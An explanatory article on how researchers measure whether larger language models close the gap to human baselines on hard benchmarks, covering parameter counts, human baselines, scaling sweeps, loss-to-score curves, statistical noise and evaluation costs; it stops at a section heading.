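# Model size and the gap to human performance on hard benchmarks

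## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what AI models can do. In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 38 AI systems on 1,680 human-written questions about the layout of places shown in videos. Human participants scored 92.2 out of 100, and the best model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 59.2. The researchers also compared open models with under one billion to nearly 400 billion parameters. They concluded that the gap on the hardest kind of question, which requires a mental map of the whole place, "will not close from scaling alone".

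Many benchmark papers find a gap between people and models, test a handful of open models in several sizes, and use the trend to judge whether larger models would close the gap. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what the terms mean. "Size" has two meanings for many recent models, "human performance" can vary by tens of points depending on who took the test and how, and "scale will close the gap" can refer to claims of very different strength.

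### Models and their sizes

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on numbers called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Model size, or parameter count, is the number of parameters in the model, so an 8B model has eight billion.

Developers often release a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes, released together and trained with a similar recipe. For example, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3 family of eight models, from 0.6B to 235B parameters. All eight are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model. Comparing two models from the same family is usually the closest an outsider can get to changing only the size.

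Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Most are closed, meaning that the developer sells access but does not release the weights. The developer usually keeps the parameter count secret too, so the model with the best score on a benchmark often can't be plotted by size.

Open-weight models can still be large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that model on puzzles from a hobbyist website. It got 60.7% right, compared with 60.0% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.8% for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

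Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. It has pools of 896 small sub-networks ("experts") and selects 16 for each token. Its total parameters are all the weights that have to be stored, 2.8 trillion, and its active parameters are the weights used for a given token, 104 billion. Some developers put both counts in the name, so Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so its two counts are the same.

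This makes "larger" ambiguous. Qwen3-235B-A22B has seven times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-32B, but about a third fewer active ones. Li and colleagues plot their curves against total parameters and mark the mixture-of-experts models, because the total overstates their computation per token. The active count can understate their performance. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that its mixture-of-experts models can match dense models trained on the same data while using a fifth of the active parameters.

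### Questions that people write

A benchmark is human-authored when people wrote its questions, rather than a template-filling program or a model. Of the 16 spatial and video benchmarks that Li and colleagues compare, including their own, ten combine manual and automatic methods, four are fully manual and two are automatic. They chose human writers for their own benchmark because automatic captions and object detections rarely capture the evidence its questions are about.

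This work is labour-intensive. Their 12 annotators spent roughly 804 hours on quality checks, or almost half an hour per question, not counting the writing. Harder material takes more labour. Problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, typically take a specialist several hours to solve, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the full set at 338 problems. That page also records that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Answer keys written by experts can still be wrong, and a wrong key lowers the score of any model that answers the question correctly.

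So human-authored sets tend to be small. The exceptions mostly use questions that people had already written for some other reason. Sharma and colleagues took 23,777 puzzles from twelve years of Puzzling Stack Exchange, a site where the person who posts a puzzle marks the correct solution, but they compared nine models on 255 of them. Solutions on the site are free-form text, so for the sets they scored, a language model extracted a short reference answer from each solution, and a person checked a sample of 50.

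The paper estimates that a score on its 255 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so it does not treat the two-point difference between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (49.8) and its successor Sonnet 5.5 (47.8) as meaningful. This problem is constant in size comparisons, since neighbouring sizes in a family are often only a few points apart.

The other weakness is leakage. Questions on the public internet get into training data, so a model may be remembering the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public code repositories. For at least some tasks, every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than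 Humans?* (2026) treats benchmark scores as a mix of memory and generalisation.

If larger models retain more of their training data, which seems likely, a leaked benchmark will raise their scores more than those of smaller models and make size look more useful than it is.

Benchmark makers have two partial defences. One is to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. The other is to use questions posted after a model's training cutoff. Sharma and colleagues set aside 254 puzzles posted from May 2026 onward, after the cutoff of six of their nine models. Only 56 of those were in the shared test, and the researchers call these later puzzles only a useful check.

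### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. It varies a lot with the group and the conditions. The gap is the human baseline minus the model's score, in points.

Li and colleagues measured this directly. Their five participants scored 92.2 when they saw the question together with the video and could go back and look again. They scored 86.6 when they had to watch first, without knowing the question, and answer from memory. Gemini-3.1-Pro is 33.0 points behind on the first comparison and 27.4 behind on the second. (The authors use the first for this model, since it too gets the question and the video frames together.)

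Whether a model outscores humans can depend on how the human results are combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which is above the team average but below the combined score.

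The competition also had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. Reweighting for this raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. According to the write-up, this may not be a good correction, because the same reweighting would give o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. More time would probably have helped the people as well. Those who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each.

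Tools are part of the conditions too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises, and reported that Microsoft's AI system was about four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 doctors, all generalists, scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The AI system scored 85%. Doctors at work can look things up and ask a specialist, so 19.9% is a baseline for generalists working from memory. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done with their usual resources.

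*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task within a soft limit of four hours, and they could use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. Because this baseline is the score of a person working with a model, a gap to it is a different quantity from a gap to unaided people.

Human performance also depends on which people are measured. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared models with human annotators at telling whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. One human beat every model, but several models beat all 72 of the other humans, so whether a gap exists on that task depends on whether "human performance" means the best person or a typical one. For *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of experiments, the organisers sought specialists. About three quarters of the participants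 held doctorates, and each person's field was matched to the questions. Participants answered twice, first unaided and then with background material, to mirror what the models received.

A baseline is useful to readers only if its conditions are reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, calls for details that are not specific to those fields: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, the testing conditions, and any important difference from the test the model took.

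### What "scale closes the gap" can mean

People who say that scale will close a gap may have any of these in mind:

1. Larger models score higher.
2. The gap shrinks with size.
3. The gap would reach zero at a size someone could build.

With one test and one fixed human score, the first two can look like the same statement. Every point a model gains is a point off the gap, by subtraction. What separates them in practice is how much of the gap goes, and for that it helps to have a number:

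share of the gap closed = (large − small) / (human − small)

Here "small" and "large" are the scores of the smaller and the larger model, and "human" is the human baseline.

On an invented benchmark, people score 90, a 4B model scores 40 and a 400B model scores 50. The hundredfold increase in size raises the score by ten points, or 25%. The share of the gap closed is (50 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 20%. One author could write that performance improves with scale and another that scale barely narrows the gap, without disagreeing about the facts.

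Any problem with the human baseline also affects the share. If the people in the example had worked under a harsh time limit and scored 60, the same ten points would be half the gap. The share also depends on which two model sizes the author picked as endpoints, so it isn't very informative without that size range.

The claim that the gap will reach zero is much stronger than the claim that it shrinks, because it concerns models that were not run in the comparison. It requires an assumption about how the curve continues and a view about what size of model is affordable. In the invented example, if each further hundredfold increase in size brought another ten points, models would match people after four more increases, at forty billion billion parameters, a size nobody is going to build. This calculation assumes a straight line, and a curve that bends upward would give a different answer.

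This gap may still close even if size alone isn't enough to close it. Later models differ from earlier ones in more than size, and any of those other differences might help.

### What changes along with size

One of those differences is training data, which can change a great deal between generations. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor, Qwen2.5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that, before post-training, the 8B Qwen3 model performs about as well as the 14B Qwen2.5 model, and the 32B Qwen3 model about as well as the 72B Qwen2.5 model. The report attributes this to architecture and training methods as well as data. A chart that mixes the two generations will therefore show smaller models matching larger ones for reasons that have little to do with size.

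All Qwen3 models were trained on roughly the same amount of data, so differences in data quantity don't complicate comparisons between them, but differences in training compute do. Training compute, the total calculation used in training, grows roughly with active parameters multiplied by tokens. On the same data, a dense 32B model takes about eight times the compute of a dense 4B model. A curve of performance against size within the family therefore shows the combined effect of size and compute, and we can't tell from it which of them helped.

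Post-training is all training after the initial stage of learning to predict text, including instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers). It can differ between models in the same family. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the 32B and 235B Qwen3 models learned to answer both with and without written-out reasoning through their own post-training. The models from 0.6B to 14B, along with the 30B mixture of experts, learned to do so by distillation, which means training on the larger models' outputs. The 14B and 32B models therefore differ in post-training as well as size. This probably flattens the curve of performance against size, because the small models were trained on the large models' outputs.

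Training can substantially raise a model's benchmark score without changing its size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists. In the original Qwen3 release, without reasoning, the 4B model scored 41.7 and the 8B model 39.3, so doubling the size did not improve the score. A later release of the 4B model scored 62.0, about 20 points higher with the same number of parameters, which shows that the earlier scores of around 40 were not the limit for small models.

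In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra computation. Li and colleagues compared nine models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 2.5 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) to a gain of 6.7 (Qwen3.5-9B), with no steady relation to size. Some of the failures had little to do with spatial ability, because Qwen3.5 models sometimes used all 32,000 of their allowed tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off for all their size curves. This keeps its uneven effects out of the comparison between sizes, but the curves don't show how the models perform with reasoning, one of their main aids.

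## How a scaling sweep is run and read

A scaling sweep runs one benchmark, under one protocol, on several models of different sizes. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports a small sweep with an error interval for each model's overall score. In its metadata extraction task, a model reads a paper that introduces a dataset and fills in 30 fields about the dataset, such as its licence and how people collected the data. The sweep has no human score, so it can't show the gap to human performance, but it is a good example of the other steps.

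### The steps, on a worked example

The researchers used four dense models from one family, Qwen3, with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters. Models from different families also differ in training data and design, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

They then kept the test the same for every size. Each model got the same instructions and the full text of the paper in a single call. The decoding settings, which govern how a model picks its next token, have to match as well, and so do the cap on answer length and the reasoning mode. CroissantMiner's standard settings are a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, and at most 4,096 tokens of output. (Prompt and answer format can move scores by themselves, and not always equally at every size.)

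Every model also has to answer the same items. The researchers dropped one of the 88 test papers for all four models because it was too long, and scored the 66 on which all four produced valid output. This makes the comparison fair item by item but may hide part of the effect of size. If the small models produced most of the invalid output, dropping those papers removes some of their worst failures and makes the curve look flatter than it would if failures scored zero.

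Fixed rules score ten "core" fields, such as the dataset's name. A language model scores the other 20, which mostly call for longer answers about how people made the dataset and how others should use it. The composite score is the average over all 30 fields.

| Qwen3 model | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core fields | 0.586 | 0.577 | 0.659 | 0.615 |
| Longer fields | 0.272 | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0.484 |
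| Composite | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.482 | 0.528 |
| 95% interval of the composite | 0.359–0.394 | 0.411–0.452 | 0.458–0.506 | 0.505–0.554 |

The next step is to plot score against the logarithm of size, so that every doubling takes up the same width, and to fit a curve. The simplest is a log-linear trend, score = a + b × log₁₀(size), where b is the gain for each tenfold increase in size. From the two end points,

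b = (0.528 − 0.376) / log₁₀(32/4) = 0.152 / 0.903 ≈ 0.17

A least-squares line through all four points has the same slope and passes within 0.01 of each. On a 100-point scale, that is 17 points per tenfold increase.

The slope depends on which fields the benchmark includes. When the two groups are fitted separately, the longer fields gain 0.23 with each tenfold increase in model size, and the core fields gain about 0.05. On a benchmark with only core fields, the same four models would have produced a nearly flat line, and readers might have concluded that size hardly matters for metadata extraction.

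The last step is to draw the human baseline as a horizontal line and see how far below it the models fall. CroissantMiner has no such line, because its reference answers come from people who checked and corrected a draft by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers did not score a person working unaided. They compare the ladder with frontier models instead. The best of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 on the full test set, and Arda and colleagues conclude that scaling within an open-weight family "does not close that gap". That is true of the sizes they ran. But their own line, if it held, would reach 0.709 somewhere near 350B, so the data don't show that a larger model of the same kind would fall short. (Whether a line fitted up to 32B can be trusted that far is another matter.)

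### Three designs and what each holds fixed

CroissantMiner compares models of different sizes that one developer released together. Two other designs are common, and they differ in how much else changes with size.

| Design | What stays the same | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained for the purpose | Data, tokenizer, training recipe | Little besides size, if the training settings suit each size |
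| Sizes released in one family | Developer, generation, most of the architecture | Tokens per parameter, distillation, post-training |
| Pooled panel of many families | The test | Nearly everything about how developers made the models |

The cleanest design is to train models specifically for the sweep, because researchers can then attribute differences between the models to choices they made themselves. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, did this with models from 14 million to 600 million parameters. But the design is expensive. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that separating the effect of size from that of data requires a broad grid of size and data combinations, each with near-optimal training settings. The models therefore tend to be tiny, and a 600-million-parameter model will probably get almost nothing right on a hard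 human-written benchmark.

Released model families are much cheaper to use, since someone else has paid for the training. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the dense Qwen3 series for size studies because it offers "a smooth continuum of sizes". However, the training recipe is not the same for every size.

Model families also differ in how many training tokens they use per parameter. All Qwen3 models saw about 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6B model and about 1,100 for the 32B model. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, so the largest has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and saw seven times the data. A Qwen3 curve is closer to the effect of size at fixed data, while a Gemma 3 curve combines the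 effects of size and data, so their slopes don't measure the same thing.

Distillation is another. Alibaba used it in post-training for the smaller Qwen3 models. Google used it from the start for every Gemma 3 model, training each to match a teacher model's probabilities for a sample of 256 possible tokens at each position.

Post-training can also differ between releases, as with the two versions of Qwen3-4B, and mixing releases can reverse a trend. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists 63.4 for the original 8B model and 69.6 for the later 4B, so a sweep using the newest version of each size would show the smaller model ahead.

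A pooled panel puts models from many developers on one chart. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used models from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mistral models. It correlated model size with the similarity between a model's internal activity and people's brain scans. This similarity is not a benchmark gap, but the study design is the same. Pooling gives more data points and a wider range of sizes, and a pattern that holds across developers is less likely to result from one developer's training methods.

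However, the models in such a panel differ in recipe as well as size. In CroissantMiner's main results, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, scores 0.391, while Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion, scores 0.634. The Qwen3 ladder shows that larger models do better at this task, but comparing these two models by size alone would suggest the opposite.

One remedy is to check whether the pooled result holds within families. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested whether 27 compressed models from 13 families could still define rare words. Other groups had already published these models with the weights stored at lower precision. Across the panel, larger models kept more of their definitions (a rank correlation of 0.72). The researchers acknowledged that this confounds size with family, so they repeated the comparison within six families. The larger model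 was damaged less in five of them, which is much better evidence about size than the pooled correlation.

### From size to loss

One theory of why larger models should score higher links size to loss and loss to benchmark scores.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

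L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from the published charts and found that these constants fit it badly. Their corrected version is

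L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to a fitting procedure that stopped too early and to the rounding of the published constants.

With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives

8B: 1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0752 = 2.0657
70B: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The loss falls by 0.092, or about 4%, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rises from 12.7% to 13.9%. The original constants give losses of 2.028 and 1.937, a fall of 0.091. The two falls are nearly the same because the correction mostly affects the data term, which cancels when the data are fixed.

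Each tenfold increase in size cuts the size term by about 55%. Going from 70B to 700B parameters would lower the loss by only another 0.045. Under the formula, the returns to size diminish but never reach zero.

The formula can also be used to roughly estimate how much of a family's trend comes from data. For Gemma 3, if we ignore distillation, about an eighth of the predicted fall in loss between the 1B and 27B models comes from the extra training tokens and the rest from size.

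These constants apply to one dataset and one training method, so they won't predict the loss of a Qwen or Gemma model exactly. The form of the equation is also open to revision. In the Chinchilla form, the benefit of size is the same however much data there is. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact. On one full grid of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla form's. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling-law research and found that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method vary between papers, and that any of these differences may change the conclusions.

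### From loss to score

The loss formula gives no benchmark score. To get one, researchers usually add a second curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows a method from Meta's Llama 3, which predicts loss from size and data and then fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each benchmark. A common way to write such a curve is

accuracy = c + (m − c) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

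Here c is the score from guessing, m is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness.

Suppose that on an invented four-option test, c is 25%, m is 95%, L₀ is 1.95 and k is 40. With the corrected formula and 1.4 trillion tokens, the results would be:

| Size | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.250 | 25.0% |
| 8B | 2.066 | 25.7% |
| 70B | 1.974 | 44.4% |
| 700B | 1.929 | 73.9% |

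Loss falls most between 1B and 8B parameters, where accuracy rises by less than one point, and least between 70B and 700B, where accuracy rises by almost 30 points. A researcher who stopped at 8B would see accuracy flat at chance and couldn't tell whether larger models would do better or whether no model of this kind could ever learn the task.

Accuracy can stay flat like this because it counts only finished, correct answers. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model puts on the right option may rise from 5% to 20% while some wrong option still has more. If the model answers with its most likely option, the score doesn't move. Multi-step questions have the same property. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 70% per step it solves 3%, and at 90% it solves 35%. (This assumes that the steps are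 independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake.)

Gemma 3's published scores show both ends of an S-curve within one family. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models scored 2.2, 4.0, 6.3 and 10.0. The gains grew at each step, even though each step multiplied model size by a smaller factor. On the MATH benchmark, the same models scored 48.0, 75.6, 83.8 and 89.0, with gains that shrank as the scores neared 100.

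A logistic trend handles both cases by using odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. From 1B to 27B, the gain in percentage points is five times larger on MATH than on SimpleQA, but the odds rise ninefold on MATH and fivefold on SimpleQA. So a small gain in points near the floor isn't good evidence that scores on a benchmark depend only weakly on model size.

The two-part theory rests on assumptions that often fail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two: that average loss is enough to predict every task score, and that a logistic curve describes how score depends on loss. The first has decent support when the training data stay the same. In the experiments of *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models of every size and training strategy fell on a single curve for each task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports that models with equal loss have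 similar abilities if the mix of training data is fixed, though the curve varies greatly from task to task and doesn't always rise steadily.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a finding that models with identical pretraining loss can differ substantially on benchmark tasks, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory, that equal loss means equal scores. The theory's support comes from experiments that kept the training data the same, so it is best supported for models trained for the purpose, less so for released families and least for pooled panels. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and scores because it changes benchmark scores in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

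*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scaling curves closely fit a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting could change the trend completely.

It is hard to choose between a log-linear and a logistic fit with four or five model sizes, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem for scores plotted against reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling of the S-curve was poorly determined without much longer training runs, so the researchers fitted a log-linear trend to the range they could observe. This is also reasonable for a size sweep, but the fitted line describes only the observed range and gives no estimate of the ceiling.

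### How noise limits the reading

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. For answers that are either right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions and 40% accuracy, that is √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

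Comparing two models combines the errors of both. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, √2 times that of a single score. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times the standard error, so without pairing, two sizes must differ by nearly 10 points before we can rule out chance. Gemma 3 12B scored 40.9 and the 27B model 42.4. On its own, that 1.5-point gap is very weak evidence that the larger model is better.

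The same error affects the slope. A threshold of 9.6 points on the difference between 4B and 32B is equivalent to about 11 points per tenfold increase in size. If a sweep with 200 questions found identical scores at both ends, the data would still be compatible with a true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase. Papers that report a flat trend rarely use enough questions to rule out such a gain.

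Pairing by item helps a lot, and it requires no extra runs if every model answered the same questions. Instead of comparing two averages, we look at the difference on each question. Suppose a smaller model gets 80 of 200 questions right and a larger one gets 94. Unpaired, the difference is 7 points with a standard error of 4.9, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose the larger model got 24 questions right that the smaller one missed, and missed 10 that the smaller one got right. They agree on the other 166, so those questions provide no evidence about which model is better. The paired standard error is 2.9 points, which makes the difference statistically significant.

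The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

When two models have equal standard errors and a correlation r of 0.5, the standard error of their difference equals that of either model alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this is a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks. In our example, it lowers the threshold from 9.6 points to 6.8.

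A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, even though it takes less compute, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between questions that averaging can't remove.

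Some benchmarks include several questions about the same text or video. Scores on these questions aren't independent, because a model that misreads the text will probably miss several of them. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. CroissantMiner accounts for this by resampling whole papers rather than single fields. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

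Using a language model as a judge adds error that more questions won't always fix. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated that the smallest difference detectable on benchmarks scored by a judge from 0 to 5 is between 0.41 and 1.24 points. The median of 60 improvements reported in published papers was 0.28. In CroissantMiner, the judge's verdicts matched people's on 71.5% of 200 test cases, a sample that included extra difficult ones, and were usually more lenient when they differed. Equal leniency towards models of every size would raise all the scores without changing the slope much, but leniency towards fluent wrong answers could favour some sizes over others.

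Testing every pair of sizes can also produce false positives. Eight sizes make 28 pairs, and at the usual significance threshold one or two of those would look significant even if size made no difference. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that corrects for this and estimates how many questions a comparison needs. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 questions if the two models' scores are not paired by question, and about half that if they are paired and have a correlation of 0.5. Many human-written benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. Testing the slope across all the sizes is usually better than testing pairs, because it is a single test that uses all the data.

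The trend across CroissantMiner's model sizes holds up well. The intervals for 14B and 32B just touch, but the difference of 0.046 is 2.6 times its standard error even without pairing. The slope of 0.17 per tenfold increase in size is accurate to about ±0.03. The shape of the curve is much less certain. The slope falls from about 0.20 between 4B and 14B to 0.13 between 14B and 32B, but the second figure has an error of roughly ±0.10, so this is weak evidence that the curve is levelling off. The 14B and 32B models also had different post-training, so even a real bend might not be due to size.

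### Which parameter count to plot

Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, so each has two possible positions on the logarithmic size axis. Testing on more questions can't resolve this ambiguity. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the total count is about ten times the active count.

Counting active parameters instead of total parameters can reverse the trend. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives MATH scores of 61.6 for the dense 32B base model and 71.8 for the 235B mixture-of-experts base model. That is a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in total parameters. But the mixture has fewer active parameters than the dense model, so the score falls as active parameters increase. The score also falls as training compute increases, because compute depends on active parameters and the mixture used about a third less of it than the dense model.

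Total and active parameter counts are both valid measures of model size. Performance may follow the total count more closely on tasks that depend mostly on recalling facts, and the active count on tasks that depend on long reasoning. This is a guess, and a sweep that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models can't confirm it without several mixture-of-experts models of different shapes.

That division is a guess, and a sweep containing both kinds of model would need several mixtures of different shapes to confirm it.

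It is safest to fit the line to dense models only and plot each mixture-of-experts model separately, at both its total and active parameter counts. In CroissantMiner, the line through the dense Qwen3 models predicts 0.54 at 35B and 0.36 at 3B. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 0.634, above both predictions. The line and this score come from slightly different sets of papers, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Qwen 3.6 belongs to a later generation, and plotting by either total or active parameters would not correct for that.

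Even for dense models, the parameter count can include or exclude embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. They make up 30% of Gemma 3 1B but only about 5% of the 27B model, so leaving them out stretches the left side of the chart. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found that this choice, together with the use of small models, largely explains why two well-known studies reported different exponents (0.73 and about 0.50) for how fast model size should grow with training compute. The effect is minor for sweeps that start at 4B or above, but it can noticeably change the slope for those that start below 1B.

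## Why most sweeps stop at small and medium open models

More questions, repeated runs and several prompt wordings all make a size comparison more reliable, and each of them multiplies its cost. For one model, the cost of producing the answers is roughly

cost = questions × tokens per answer × price per token × repeats × prompt variants

The cost of a sweep is the total cost of running all its models. Input tokens add to this, especially when each question comes with a long document or a video. For researchers who use their own hardware, GPU time replaces the price per token, but the other factors are the same.

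Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model writes 10,000 tokens on each. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, one run of the benchmark costs $10. A sweep of five model sizes, with three prompts and four repeats, takes 60 runs and costs $600. With reasoning off and 500 tokens per answer, the same sweep would cost $30.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists a September 2025 price of $75 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive frontier model. Adding it to the sweep at that price would cost $375 per 10,000-token pass and $4,500 for all twelve passes, 7.5 times the cost of the other five models together.

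### A real bill

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on puzzles that require drawing a path across a grid while obeying rules shown as symbols. The puzzles are program-generated rather than human-written, but the paper lists the tokens and GPU time for every model. All the tests ran on one server with four Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory.

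| Model | Output tokens (millions) | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 215.4 | 410.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 489.8 | 719.8 |
| Three other models | 84.9 | 159.7 |
| Total | 833.1 | 1,367.1 |

The two Qwen models used 83% of the GPU time, and size explains little of this. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B have the same number of parameters and received about the same amount of input, but the Qwen model took 40 times as long because it generated 48 times as many tokens. On the original puzzles, it averaged about 31,000 tokens at the easiest level and 50,000 at the hardest.

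The 397B model's total is high partly because Kaesberg and colleagues ran it in extra experiments. On the original puzzles, it wrote about 24,000 to 36,000 tokens per puzzle, fewer than the 27B model. They also cite slow generation, but by their own figures the 397B model was faster, producing about 680,000 output tokens per A100-hour compared with 525,000 for the 27B, probably because it is a mixture of experts. At these rates, a single pass through the 500 test puzzles would take roughly 22 A100-hours with the 397B model and 38 with the 27B.

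Testing all seven models cost about $2,700, assuming $2 per A100-hour, so GPU time was not what made the 397B model hard to run.

At the usual 16-bit precision, the model was too large for the GPUs' memory. Each weight takes two bytes, so 397 billion weights need about 800 GB, and the four GPUs had 320 GB. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this requirement, because all the experts have to be in memory. Even 8-bit precision would have needed almost 400 GB. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, which takes about 200 GB and leaves room for the model's working memory.

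By the same arithmetic, such a server can hold at most 160 billion uncompressed parameters, and fewer in practice. This is probably a major reason so many sweeps end between 30B and 100B. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, or 18 of these GPUs.

Sweeps that involve training tend to stop at even smaller models. Kaesberg and colleagues also trained two models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, and chose 4B and 8B models because larger ones exceeded their budget. Training those two took about 1,500 A100-hours, more than testing the other seven models.

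### Compression as a confound

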